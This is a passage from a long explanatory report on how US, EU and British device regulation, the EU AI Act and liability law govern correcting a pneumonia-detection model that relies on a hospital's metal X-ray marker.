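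A hospital has no general right to approve or reject an update made under a plan. The FDA suggests that manufacturers consider whether users will be able to opt out of updates and whether the manufacturer will be able to return devices to a previous version. A hospital that wants either option can look for it in the plan or ask for it in the contract.

### Whether a plan can cover a confounder nobody foresaw

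A plan can cover a confounder that nobody has identified yet if the manufacturer described its category in advance. Researchers have known for years that chest X-ray models can learn text, side markers and tokens, so a manufacturer can prepare for these without knowing which hospital will use which token. Similarly, in the FDA's example of software that analyses skin lesions, a plan can name minimum camera specifications without listing every future smartphone.

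A promise to "remove any spurious feature we discover" would probably be too vague, because the manufacturer could not say in advance what data it would need, how it would alter the model or what result would count as success. The promise would also let the manufacturer decide later which features are spurious, which can require medical judgement. But a plan that covered only text and tokens would not let the manufacturer remove an unexpected confounder, such as the eye makeup in the Google study.

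A plan that names the right category of change does not cover a correction that needs a method the plan does not describe. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a manufacturer planned to retrain software that recommends ventilator settings, but then had to use a different reference standard, a different way of establishing the right answer for each patient. The FDA says the manufacturer would need a new submission, even though the plan included the retraining.

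The same problem could arise with the pneumonia model if the manufacturer found that its labeling software had counted every mention of possible pneumonia as a case, and asked radiologists to relabel the images. If the protocol relied on the old labels, relabeling would put the correction outside the plan. A radiologist's labels for tokens or chest drains might not cause this problem, since they would not redefine pneumonia, but a careful manufacturer would describe them in the protocol too.

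A badly chosen performance target could also block a good correction. In the invented example below, the plan allows AUROC to fall by no more than 0.02 on any test.

| Test images | Original model | Corrected model | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals A and B pooled | 0.93 | 0.82 | No |
| Hospital A alone | 0.80 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Hospital B alone | 0.75 | 0.76 | Yes |
| Outside hospital | 0.72 | 0.78 | Yes |

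The corrected model performs no worse within either training hospital and better at the outside one. It fails only the pooled test, where the original model scored higher by recognising the hospital. The manufacturer still could not release the corrected model under the protocol. A better plan would set targets for each hospital and for outside sites, and test whether adding or removing a token changes the score.

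Manufacturers can't ignore such a result just because they believe the correction is right. The FDA says that departing from an authorised plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", legal terms for a product that a company may not sell. The agency can seize products or ask a court for an injunction. A company that wants to change its tests usually has to submit a revised plan, and so loses much of the time the original plan was supposed to save.

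If a manufacturer seeks clearance for a new device by comparing it with one that has a plan, the law requires it to use the version of the older device that existed before any changes under the plan. Until the FDA clears a later submission that includes the correction, a new device could therefore be compared with a pneumonia model that still used the token and whose pooled results were too high. A careful reviewer could allow for the difference, but only if they knew about the token.

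### When a hospital edits the model itself

A hospital with its own data scientists and access to the network might be able to remove the token sooner than the manufacturer. Under US device law, doing so would risk making the hospital a remanufacturer, which is anyone who changes a finished device in a way that significantly alters its performance, safety specifications or intended use. The definition depends on the work done on the device, whatever kind of organisation does it.

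The FDA published guidance on remanufacturing in May 2024. In a webinar on the guidance that September, FDA staff said that many software changes are likely to be remanufacturing (transcript, FDA's *Final Guidance*, 2024). One of them, Katelyn Bittleman, added that this is most likely true of changes that the FDA has not reviewed through a marketing submission. The agency offers a flowchart for judging changes to parts and materials but says not to use it for software, partly because traditional statistics cannot determine the probability of a software failure.

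Improving a device does not exempt the hospital. In the staff's example, someone replaces the cracked lens of an endoscope, a camera for looking inside the body, with a better lens from another FDA-cleared model by the same manufacturer. The repair is still likely to be remanufacturing because it changes the endoscope's optical performance. By the same reasoning, a hospital could not defend its edit by showing that the pneumonia model now makes fewer mistakes.

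A remanufacturer has the same duties as the original manufacturer. The hospital would have to register with the FDA, list the altered model and get any authorisation the change requires. It would also need a quality system, suitable labeling, and procedures for reporting injuries and corrections. A large academic hospital might manage this, but it would be a heavy burden for one feature in one product.

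Wilder's (2024) webinar slides, *Remanufacturing of Medical Devices*, list software work that is likely not remanufacturing: installing updates that the manufacturer has provided or authorised, reinstalling the manufacturer's software, and returning to a previous configuration. A hospital can therefore normally install a corrected model from the manufacturer without taking on a remanufacturer's duties. It may also be able to return to an older version if an update introduces a spurious feature.

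The table applies these rules to steps a hospital might take against the token. Only one of the examples, installing an authorised update, comes from the FDA.

| Hospital's action | Likely remanufacturing? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Disregards one patient's score | No | The model stays the same |
| Moves the alarm threshold within the range the product offers | Probably not | The manufacturer designed the device to allow it |
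| Retrains the network without the token | Yes | The model's performance changes |
| Suppresses the token inside the network | Yes | The model's performance changes, even if the weights do not |
| Installs the manufacturer's corrected version | No | The manufacturer has authorised the update |

Changing the X-rays is a harder case. If technicians stop using the metal token, the hospital has changed its own routine, not the device. But a model that has learned to associate the token with pneumonia would then give all of that hospital's patients lower scores, and might miss some who are ill. Technicians also need some way to mark the patient's left and right sides. Adding software that erases the token before the image reaches the model raises the same safety concern, and the FDA might consider that software part of an altered device.

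If the manufacturer cooperates, the hospital's data scientists could still identify the token, label local images and test a corrected version, while the manufacturer approves the change and deals with the FDA. The guidance also covers outside groups that act on a manufacturer's behalf. This arrangement would use the hospital's knowledge without making the hospital solely responsible for the device, but the manufacturer could still refuse to release the correction.

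These rules apply only to devices. The kidney equation probably falls outside device law, in which case a laboratory that removes a race coefficient from it is not remanufacturing a device.

### Reporting the fault and recalling the model

A manufacturer may have to report a correction even when the change needs no new clearance. Under 21 CFR Part 806, it has 10 working days to tell the FDA about a correction or removal that it began in order to reduce a risk to health. A software update can count as a correction, because the term includes modifying a device that stays with its user. If the manufacturer concludes that it does not have to report, it must keep a record of why.

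Whether this rule covers removing the token depends on how the token affected the model's results. If the model was missing pneumonia at hospitals that did not use the token, the update reduces a risk to health and the manufacturer should report it. If tests showed that the token barely affected anyone's score, the manufacturer could reasonably treat its removal as an improvement. Manufacturers have an incentive to call the update an improvement, since a recall can damage sales and raise questions about earlier patients. Hospitals can make that description harder to defend by sending the manufacturer cases in which the token changed the result.

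DiMe notes that the FDA has separate guidance for changes made during a recall or correction. A manufacturer may have one duty to report the fault and another to get clearance for the remedy. For example, it could warn hospitals about the token immediately and send them the corrected model once the FDA has cleared it.

Hospitals must also report to the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days if a device may have caused or contributed to a patient's death. For a serious injury, they normally report to the manufacturer. These rules work best when someone can see that a device has failed. A doctor whose patient's pneumonia went undetected may never learn that the model gave a low score because a token was missing. The FDA acknowledges a related gap when it asks manufacturers with change plans how they will track misdiagnoses that do not meet the criteria for an adverse event.

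The agency also asks those manufacturers to consider whether they will run earlier patients' data through the updated model and make the new results available, but the guidance does not require them to do so. For the pneumonia model, this could identify people whose scores had been too low. It would be most useful soon after the X-ray, while a doctor could still act on the result.

If a manufacturer refuses to act, the FDA can order a recall under 21 CFR Part 810. It must first find a reasonable probability that the device would cause serious harm or death. It can then order the company to stop distributing the device and to tell users to stop using it. This is the strongest power any US authority has over a cleared model, but it is poorly suited to a single feature because the order would take the whole pneumonia detector out of use, and the manufacturer would still have to produce a version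 that works without the token.

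## European and British rules on changing a model after approval

In the European Union, the manufacturer of the pneumonia model would have to consider two laws before removing the model's reliance on the metal token. The Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021 and covers software intended for diagnosis or treatment. The AI Act covers AI in many industries and treats most diagnostic models as high-risk, but its main requirements for medical devices do not apply until 2 August 2028. As of December 2026, the device regulation therefore settles almost every question about who may correct a model. A reform now before the European Parliament could keep most of the AI Act from ever applying directly to medical devices.

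### When the manufacturer needs approval

In the EU, manufacturers pay a notified body, usually a private company that a national authority has designated, to check a device before it goes on sale. No EU agency clears devices as the FDA does. Manufacturers can certify a device themselves only if it is in class I, the lowest-risk group, and most class I devices qualify. *A decade of review in global regulation and research of artificial intelligence* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how the EU regulation classifies software. A program that provides information for diagnosis or treatment is normally class IIa. It is class IIb if it could lead to a serious decline in a patient's health, and class III if it informs life-threatening decisions. A pneumonia detector would probably be class IIa or IIb.

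For a class III device, the notified body must approve any change that could affect safety or performance. It decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the existing certificate. For class IIa and most class IIb devices, the certificate covers the manufacturer's quality system, and the notified body examines the technical files of only a sample of products. The manufacturer must report planned substantial changes to that system or to its range of devices. Its contract with the notified body sets out which design changes it must report.

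Retraining the network without the token is meant to change patients' scores, so the manufacturer could hardly argue that it leaves performance unaffected. Zhang and colleagues list re-evaluation after algorithm updates as a feature of the European system. But, as in the United States, the manufacturer is still the first to judge whether a change matters. If it decides that the change is minor, the notified body may not hear about the token until its next routine audit, and hospitals may never hear about it.

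The device regulation has no formal counterpart to the FDA's predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer can discuss likely corrections with its notified body, but the regulation does not guarantee that a correction agreed in advance will be exempt from later review.

Devices approved under the directives that the current regulation replaced can stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their class, if the manufacturer has met certain deadlines and does not significantly change the design. The manufacturer may therefore need a certificate under the current regulation before retraining the model, which gives it a reason to leave the token alone.

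If the token could lead to serious harm, the manufacturer has to act, however much the approval costs. It must report a safety correction to the national authorities, normally before carrying it out, and send a notice to the hospitals that use the device. The authorities can also require a correction, restrict sales or take the device off the market. These powers, like the FDA's power of recall, can remove a faulty model from use, but the manufacturer still has to build the corrected one.

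### When a hospital edits the model itself

Under Article 16 of the device regulation, a hospital takes on the manufacturer's duties if it changes the intended purpose of a device already on sale or modifies the device in a way that may affect its compliance. This test is stricter than the American one, which covers only significant changes. Retraining the network would almost certainly trigger these duties even if the model improved, because someone would have to show that the new version is safe. The article makes an exception for adapting a device to an individual patient, but a feature veto changes the model for every patient.

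Article 5(5) gives hospitals a way to avoid most of these duties. A hospital may make a device and use it on its own patients without a notified body's certificate, as long as the device meets the regulation's general safety and performance requirements. The hospital must also be able to justify any modification to the national authority, which suggests that the exemption can cover an altered commercial product. For the pneumonia model, the main conditions would be these:

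- The hospital does the work under a suitable quality management system.
- It explains in its records why no equivalent device on the market meets its patients' needs at the appropriate level of performance.
- It documents the model's design, performance and intended purpose, and publishes a declaration that the model meets the safety requirements.
- It reviews experience from clinical use and corrects any faults.
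- It does not transfer the model to another legal entity or produce it on an industrial scale.

The second condition suits a hospital that has found a spurious feature. If the hospital's tests show that the commercial model misses pneumonia in patients without the token, and no rival product does better, it has a good case for making its own version. That case weakens once the manufacturer releases a corrected model, and the hospital may then have to give up its own version.

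The ban on transfers means a hospital can correct the model only for its own patients. A neighboring hospital with the same product would have to repeat the work, and until it did, the same X-ray could get different scores at the two hospitals. American laboratories created similar inconsistencies when they dropped race from the kidney equation at different times. The exemption also gives a hospital no access to the network. If the manufacturer supplies only scores, or its contract forbids alterations, Article 5(5) is of little use.

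### What the AI Act will require from 2028

The AI Act calls the developer a "provider". It treats a medical model as high-risk if device law requires a notified body to assess it, and the pneumonia detector meets this condition. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk requirements for medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028, mainly because technical standards and national assessment arrangements were late. The requirements apply earlier, from 2 December 2027, to a separate list of high-risk uses that includes emergency patient triage.

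The delay covers Article 14, on human oversight, and Article 25, on who counts as a provider. It does not cover Article 43, on assessing systems, but that article has little effect on medical devices until the requirements they are assessed against are in force.

From August 2028, the provider will have to design a high-risk model so that hospital staff can oversee it. Under the version of Article 14 that the European Commission publishes, the provider can build safeguards into the model or specify measures for the hospital to carry out. Staff must be able to watch for anomalies and unexpected performance, and stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a model's output. A radiographer who notices that scores drop after the department changes its tokens would be providing the kind of oversight the article describes. But the overseer can only disregard a result or stop the system, and making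 the model ignore the token requires someone who can alter it.

In Jabbour and colleagues' trial, heat maps did little to protect clinicians from a biased model, which is a reason not to expect much from individual overseers. A provider could meet the wording of Article 14 with a similar display and still leave staff unable to recognise a spurious feature.

If a hospital has reason to think that using a model as instructed may endanger patients, Article 26 of the Act requires it to suspend use and inform the provider and the national authority. Article 20 requires a provider whose model does not comply with the Act to correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. The hospital can therefore stop using the model and propose a correction, but the provider is responsible for making it.

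### Models already on sale

A model on the market before August 2028 does not have to meet the high-risk requirements unless its design changes significantly after that deadline. It must then meet all of them, including a new assessment. The European Parliament and Council explain that the exemption covers every unit of the same type and model once one unit has lawfully gone on sale.

The timing of a correction could therefore matter greatly to a manufacturer. The table assumes that removing the token counts as a significant change in design, but the amending law does not settle whether it does.

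| Model first sold | Token removed | Do the high-risk requirements apply? |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | March 2027 | No |
| 2026 | October 2028 | Yes, from the correction onwards |
| 2026 | Never | No, except for systems intended for public authorities, from 2 August 2030 |
| October 2028 | At any time | Yes, from the start |

A manufacturer that knows about a spurious feature has a good reason to remove it before August 2028, but one that finds out later could avoid the new requirements by leaving the feature in place. The exception for public authorities may limit this problem if it covers public hospitals, but providers would still have until 2030. The Medical Device Regulation also requires a manufacturer to act if it knows its product endangers patients, whether or not the AI Act applies.

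### When a correction counts as a substantial modification

Under the AI Act, a high-risk model that has passed its assessment must be assessed again after a "substantial modification". The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines this as a change that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that either affects the model's compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes its intended purpose.

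Removing the token would not change the model's purpose, so the question is whether it affects compliance. The definition does not exempt improvements, though the manufacturer could argue that a model complies better once it no longer relies on a hospital marker. The Act requires providers to declare a model's accuracy in its instructions, and the correction may make that figure wrong. As in the earlier example of a change control plan, the pooled AUROC could fall even though the model had improved at outside hospitals.

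The Act's introductory text is broader. According to the European Commission's *Recital 128*, a system needs a new assessment whenever a change, such as a new operating system or software architecture, "may affect" its compliance. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not override its articles, so a careful manufacturer would probably assume that retraining counts. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the Act, was still preparing guidelines on the question in June 2026.

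A manufacturer can avoid a new assessment by planning the correction from the start. The European Commission's *Article 43* page describes an exemption for systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes to these systems are not substantial modifications if the provider described them in its technical documentation and the original assessment covered them. This exemption does not clearly fit the pneumonia model, because the recital describes continued learning as a system automatically adapting how it works, and the pneumonia model stays fixed until the manufacturer retrains it.

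The definition of a substantial modification is more useful for a fixed model, because it excludes any change that the provider foresaw or planned in the original assessment. The manufacturer could describe in that assessment a method for finding and removing text, side markers and tokens, much as it would in an FDA plan. The manufacturer could not rely on a method it added after discovering the token. Describing the method in advance would also help only under the AI Act, and the notified body might still have to approve the same correction under the Medical Device Regulation.

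The European Parliament and Council allowed notified bodies that already assess medical devices to check the AI Act's requirements too, provided their competence has been assessed, so one body can examine both sets of requirements together. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

### When a hospital becomes the provider

A hospital that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk model becomes its provider, according to the European Commission's *Article 25* page. The hospital then takes on the provider's duties, including risk management, technical documentation, a quality system and a new assessment. It needs the new assessment even if it keeps the altered model for itself. The original company is no longer the provider of the altered model.

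The 2026 amendments make this easier by requiring the original provider to help. It must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider targeted access for testing and validation. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. US device law gives no comparable right to assistance to a hospital that remanufactures a device.

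The duty arises only once the hospital has become a provider, so a hospital probably cannot use it to get the access it needs to make the edit. It also leaves trade secrets and intellectual property protected, so a company could cite them to withhold its training data or the network's weights. Companies can avoid the duty by specifying that nobody may turn their system into a high-risk one, but that exception does not seem to apply to a pneumonia detector, which is already high-risk.

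A hospital that qualifies for the in-house exemption in device law might not become a high-risk provider under these rules. A medical model is high-risk only if a third party has to assess it, and the exemption, in Article 5(5), removes that requirement for devices a hospital makes for itself. It is less clear whether this reasoning holds for a commercial model that was high-risk before the hospital altered it.

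Article 25 also applies when a manufacturer builds its product on someone else's network, as many pathology companies do. The two companies must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the manufacturer needs to comply with the Act. A manufacturer could use that agreement to get help removing a hospital signature from the underlying model. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless they supply a general-purpose AI model, and a specialised pathology network may not count as one. If the supplier is exempt, the manufacturer can usually edit the open network itself.

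Anyone who corrects a model needs to check how it affects different groups of patients, which may require data on ethnicity. Since July 2026, EU law has given hospitals a specific legal basis for using such sensitive data to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems. The hospital must show that other data would not be enough, delete the sensitive data afterwards and keep it from other parties. The last condition makes it harder to pool patient data with other hospitals, although a single hospital may have too few patients in a small ethnic group to detect harm. Hospitals could share summary results instead, as four American health systems did when they tested Epic's sepsis model.

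### A reform that could take devices out of most of the AI Act

On 16 December 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the Medical Device Regulation intended to reduce the burden on manufacturers. The UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023* notes that the proposal also amends the AI Act's list of product laws. It would move medical devices from Section A of that list, where the high-risk requirements apply directly, to Section B, where most of the Act does not apply directly.

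If the proposal becomes law in that form, Articles 14, 25 and 43 would no longer apply directly to the pneumonia model. The EU has already made the same change for machinery. The 2026 amendments require the Commission to add equivalent safety requirements, including those on human oversight, to machinery law by August 2028, but they do not list Article 25 among the provisions to carry over. If medical devices followed the same pattern, staff would keep the power to disregard or stop a model, while a hospital that altered one could lose its right to the original provider's help.

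TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), a statement from the association of German testing companies, warned in September against such an exit from the Act. The association has a commercial interest, since some of its members are paid for assessments as notified bodies. Supporters of the move can reply that device law already requires a safety review and that a second set of rules could delay corrections.

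The proposal would also remove the general five-year limit on certificates and have notified bodies review them periodically instead, according to Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*. This would save manufacturers work, but renewal is one of the few fixed occasions when an outsider might ask whether a model relies on a hospital marker.

None of this is law yet. The Parliament's health committee approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. In a June progress report, the Council of the EU (2026) expected the full Parliament to vote on its position in early 2027. The member states had not agreed on their own position by June either, according to EPR's *Cyprus Presidency of the Council of the EU Presents Progress Report*.

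The Commission could narrow the AI Act's requirements even if the reform fails. By 2 August 2027, it must specify where existing product law gives equal or better protection, and it may limit the matching AI Act duties. Those duties include human oversight and the rules on when a hospital becomes a provider. A hospital planning for August 2028 therefore cannot yet know which will apply.

### Britain

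Great Britain's device law is still based on the older EU directives, and approved bodies do the work that notified bodies do in the EU. Britain also accepts devices that carry the EU's CE mark. If the pneumonia model reached British hospitals with a CE mark, a European notified body would review the correction. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device regulation.

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) supports planning changes in advance. In October 2023, it joined the FDA and Health Canada in publishing five principles for predetermined change control plans. A plan should cover limited and specific changes, reflect their risks, rest on evidence, be transparent to users and account for the product's whole life. These principles are not law, so a manufacturer that follows them may still need its approved body to agree to a significant change.

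The MHRA also runs the AI Airlock, a program begun in 2024 in which developers and the regulator test how to show that new AI devices are safe. Taking part does not give a device approval. One of the first participants, Newton's Tree, brought a service that monitors AI tools after hospitals install them. Such monitoring could show that a model's scores had shifted when a hospital changed its tokens, but someone would still have to find the cause.

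The MHRA set up a national commission on AI in healthcare in September 2025 to get broader advice. The commission received 761 responses to its call for evidence, and 73% of respondents disagreed that current rules are sufficient to ensure safety and performance, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). People who answer such calls tend to have strong views, so the figure does not measure opinion across the health service.

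The commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the commission concluded current rules mostly suit products that rarely change and that a regulator can judge once, whereas AI products may change quickly and work differently in different settings. The commission recommended staged authorisation for new models, which Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* compares to learner drivers' L-plates. The Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation* also lists continuous monitoring, public access to safety information and tougher powers to protect patients among the commission's recommendations.

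Staged release could catch the token if some of the early hospitals did not use it. It would be less likely to catch reliance on chest drains, which hospitals everywhere use, unless someone checked untreated patients separately. Public safety information would help hospitals learn of faults that others had already found. None of the College's recommendations gives clinicians or hospitals the power to require a correction. The government has yet to say which recommendations it will adopt, according to the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026).

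A British hospital can generally make a device for its own patients without the usual marking, but altering a commercial product may count as making a new device. In England, National Health Service standards require an organisation that builds or installs health software to appoint a registered clinician as clinical safety officer and to keep a record of hazards and how it controls them. The officer must approve the safety case before the software goes into use. The officer therefore has formal authority to keep an altered model out of the hospital, but not to make the manufacturer alter it.

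### Who may edit the pneumonia model

The table compares the rules for a correction that changes patients' scores. The AI Act row describes the law as it will apply from August 2028 unless the EU amends it again.

| Jurisdiction | Who may make the edit | Who must approve it | What it costs a hospital to act alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The manufacturer, or a hospital that accepts a remanufacturer's duties | The FDA, unless the change is minor or falls within an authorised plan | Registration, a quality system, incident reporting and any FDA authorisation the change needs |
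| EU, Medical Device Regulation | The manufacturer, a hospital that accepts a manufacturer's duties, or a hospital acting only for its own patients | A notified body for changes that could affect safety or performance; nobody in advance under the in-house exemption | A manufacturer's full duties, or the in-house conditions: a quality system, a public declaration and a case that no equivalent product is good enough |
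| EU, AI Act | The provider, or a hospital that becomes one | Normally a notified body, if the change is a substantial modification that the original assessment did not cover | A provider's duties and a new assessment, with some help from the original provider |
| Great Britain | The manufacturer, or a hospital acting for its own patients | An approved body, or a notified body for CE-marked products; in England, also the hospital's clinical safety officer before use | Responsibility for the altered device, with a safety case and hazard record in England |

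## Who answers for harm after a correction

Even if a regulator has permitted a change to a model, liability law determines who must compensate a patient who is later harmed. Courts have decided few cases about medical AI, so lawyers must reason from cases about other software. In *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, Mello and Guha (2024) reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries involving software, in and outside health care. They found that courts do not seem to distinguish AI from traditional software, so older cases about ordering screens and surgical microscopes are a reasonable guide to how a court might treat a spurious feature.

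### The grounds for a claim

In the United States, a patient who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below the expected standard and caused the injury. A claim against a doctor is for malpractice, and courts usually set the standard by what other specialists would have done. A hospital can also be liable for its own negligence, and the Supreme Court of Georgia (1992) said it is well recognised that this includes supplying defective equipment.

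A claim against a developer usually falls under product liability, the rules that make manufacturers liable for defective designs and missing warnings. Courts have hesitated to apply these rules to software because it is not a physical object, though Hogan Lovells' *LS&HC Horizons 2023* (2023) describes the question as far from settled. In most states, the patient must also show that a reasonable, safer alternative design existed and that the injury was foreseeable. Mello and Guha found that patients struggle to sustain these claims when they can show that the software made an error but not how or why.

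Federal law can also block some state claims over devices that the FDA has reviewed, which is called pre-emption. The US Supreme Court blocked claims over a device with premarket approval in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), but allowed claims over a device cleared through a 510(k) in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996). Pre-emption would therefore probably give little protection to the manufacturer of a pneumonia detector with a 510(k).

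In the European Union, manufacturers are liable for injuries from defective products even if they were not careless. The *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) explicitly extends this rule to software, including AI that a hospital uses over the internet. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024).

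The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that the new rules cover products that go on sale after that date. Older models stay under the 1985 directive, which did not make clear whether software counted as a product. But the new directive treats a substantially modified product as a new one, so a correction in 2027 could bring a model from 2024 under the new rules.

The directive does not cover doctors, or hospitals that merely use a model. Claims against them depend on each country's negligence law. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove in such cases. It announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

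### The developer leaves in a known confounder

Suppose the developer's tests show that the pneumonia model gives low scores to X-rays without the metal token, but the developer keeps selling it unchanged. At a hospital that uses no token, a patient with pneumonia gets a low score, goes home and becomes seriously ill. The patient could sue the developer for a defective design and for failing to warn. The patient could also sue the radiologist, who had a separate duty to read the X-ray properly.

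The closest precedent is *Ruby Lowe v. Cerner Corporation*, which the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit decided in 2022. In 2016, a surgeon in Virginia removed the gallbladder of Michael Taylor, who was 25 and had sleep apnea. At 4:34 p.m., she used Cerner's software to order continuous monitoring of his blood oxygen. One of her menu choices triggered a default start time of 10:00 the next morning, which the hospital had set to suit its pharmacy. The ordering screen still showed 4:34 p.m., and the hospital could not change that display. The actual start time appeared on a later screen, at the bottom of a list of 30 orders that she could sign without reading in full. Taylor spent the night without the monitor, stopped breathing properly and suffered brain damage.

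The hospital and the surgeon's employer settled. Taylor's grandmother also sued Cerner for $50 million, and the trial court ruled for the company without a trial. The appeals court reversed that ruling by two votes to one, and three parts of its reasoning bear on the token:

- **Earlier complaints count as notice.** In 2009, a doctor at another hospital had told Cerner that its software delayed a patient's medicine until the next day. The complaint did not mention any injury, but the court held that it was enough to alert Cerner to the danger. A hospital's report about the token could have the same effect.
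- **Other people's mistakes do not automatically excuse the developer.** Nurses had also missed a check on Taylor. Under Virginia law, his grandmother only had to show that Cerner's negligence was one cause of the injury. To escape liability on this ground, Cerner would have had to prove that someone else's negligence was the sole cause.
- **Official certification does not settle the matter.** Cerner's software had a federal certificate for safety-enhanced design. The court still allowed experts to rely on industry standards for usability.

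The decision does not bind later courts, and it only allowed the case to go to trial. The flaw in that case was visible on a screen, whereas a token detector is hidden inside a network. But if the developer has already documented its model's reliance on the token, the patient can point to a specific flaw, which most plaintiffs cannot do. A working version of the model that does not rely on the token would be good evidence of a safer alternative design.

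The patient would still have to prove that the token made a difference. An expert could digitally add a token to the patient's X-ray and rerun the model. If the score rose above the alarm threshold, the model's reliance on the token would probably explain why no alarm sounded. The patient would also need to show that the radiologist would have acted on an alarm.

European rules would make this case easier for the patient to prove. Once the patient showed that the claim was plausible, a court could order the developer to disclose its tests. If the developer didn't disclose them, the court would presume that the model was defective. If the evidence was still too technical, the patient might only have to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, was likely for the court to presume it. The developer could try to rebut either presumption.

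A warning in the manual would not be a complete defense, because under the directive a warning cannot substitute for a safe product. The developer could escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the flaw, judged by the most advanced knowledge available rather than by what the company knew. Researchers have written about hospital markers in X-ray models since 2018, so this defense would probably fail for the token. It might succeed for a confounder that no existing method could find.

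### The corrected model misses a patient

A correction can also harm someone. Suppose the alarm threshold is 50. The old model gave a patient with pneumonia a score of 58, partly because of the token, and the corrected model gives 46. No alarm sounds, and the radiologist misses the disease.

The old score makes it easy to show that the correction removed the alarm. In an American court, it would be harder to establish whether the developer acted reasonably in releasing the new version. Almost any correction will break some predictions that used to be right, so one missed patient is weak evidence of negligence. A jury would need to know how many predictions the correction fixed and how many it broke, which patients the broken predictions harmed, and whether the developer had looked for such errors before release.

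The developer would have a good defense if the corrected model found more pneumonia overall and did no worse in any large group of patients. Its defense would be much weaker if tests had shown more missed cases among patients too ill to leave their beds and the developer had told nobody. The developer could also be at fault if it did not tell hospitals that their old alarm threshold no longer suited the new scores.

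In Europe, the patient would not have to prove carelessness, but would need to show that the new version was less safe than the public could expect. A missed case alone would not usually show this, since no detector finds every case. If the correction made the model defective, the developer could not argue that the model had been safe when it first went on sale, because the directive makes manufacturers responsible for defects in the updates they supply.

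The radiologist would also remain answerable if the model raised no alarm. *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* (Alabama Supreme Court, 2023) concerned a 29-year-old man who had his heart checked after his father died of a congenital heart defect. A clinic sent his measurements to HeartWise, whose software reported that his heart ultrasound was in the normal range. According to one of the clinic's doctors, nobody had interpreted the actual ultrasound images. The man died less than three weeks after the clinic told him he was healthy, and an autopsy found a congenital heart condition.

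The court revived the negligence claims against the clinic and its doctors on procedural grounds, because the lower court had never properly considered them. It rejected the negligence claim against HeartWise. Mello and Guha attribute this partly to a license agreement that left final decisions to the physicians. But it let a fraud claim against HeartWise go ahead because there was evidence that the man had relied on what the company said about its program. A developer that advertises a corrected model as "free of bias" could face a similar claim if the model relies on another spurious feature.

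### A clinician asks for a removal and is refused

Suppose a radiologist reports that the pneumonia model seems to depend on the token, and the hospital passes the report to the developer, which refuses to act. If a patient is later harmed, the report would show that both organisations knew of a possible problem. As in the Cerner case, this could matter even if nobody had been hurt when the radiologist wrote the report.

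A developer can refuse a correction without being negligent. The evidence may be weak, as it was for the attention head that responds to corner text, or tests may show that removing the feature would harm other patients. The outcome in court would depend on whether someone investigated. The developer could defend itself against a patient's claim more easily with a dated reply that includes test results than with an unanswered email. The hospital would also have to explain why it kept the model running and whether it warned other staff.

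The person who made the request must still care for patients safely. Mello's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* describes a hypothetical nurse, Ms. Dee, whose hospital uses software to warn of sepsis. Before the hospital bought it, nurses screened patients themselves at the start of each shift. If Ms. Dee had complained that the software's warnings came too late, she could hardly argue later that she had relied on the absence of a warning. A complaint could therefore increase her legal risk unless the hospital gave her time to keep screening patients by hand.

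Clinicians who distrust a model may also start to override it, which is risky if the model is right. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which members of the public, acting as jurors, read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a chest abnormality. The researchers, including Michael Bernstein and Grayson Baird, randomly assigned the jurors to one of five versions of the story. One version did not mention AI. The others varied whether the AI had also missed the problem and whether the jurors learned how often it made mistakes.

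AZmed, a company that sells X-ray software, reports that a study had 1,334 participants and that 72.9% held the radiologist liable for missing an abnormality the AI had found. Jurors were more lenient when the AI had missed it too, according to Penn State. This gives doctors a reason to agree with a model even when they doubt it.

AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that information about the AI's error rates reduced the extra blame. This suggests that publishing a model's flaws could protect clinicians who override it for good reason. The experiment did not test whether jurors would respond the same way to evidence of a spurious feature.

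The order in which a doctor reads the image and sees the AI's result also seems to matter. In a follow-up experiment, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a 50-year-old who had a brain scan in an emergency department. The AI flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist missed a bleed and judged the scan normal. Doctors then gave the patient a clot-dissolving drug, which worsened the bleeding and caused permanent brain damage (AJMC, *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability*, 2026).

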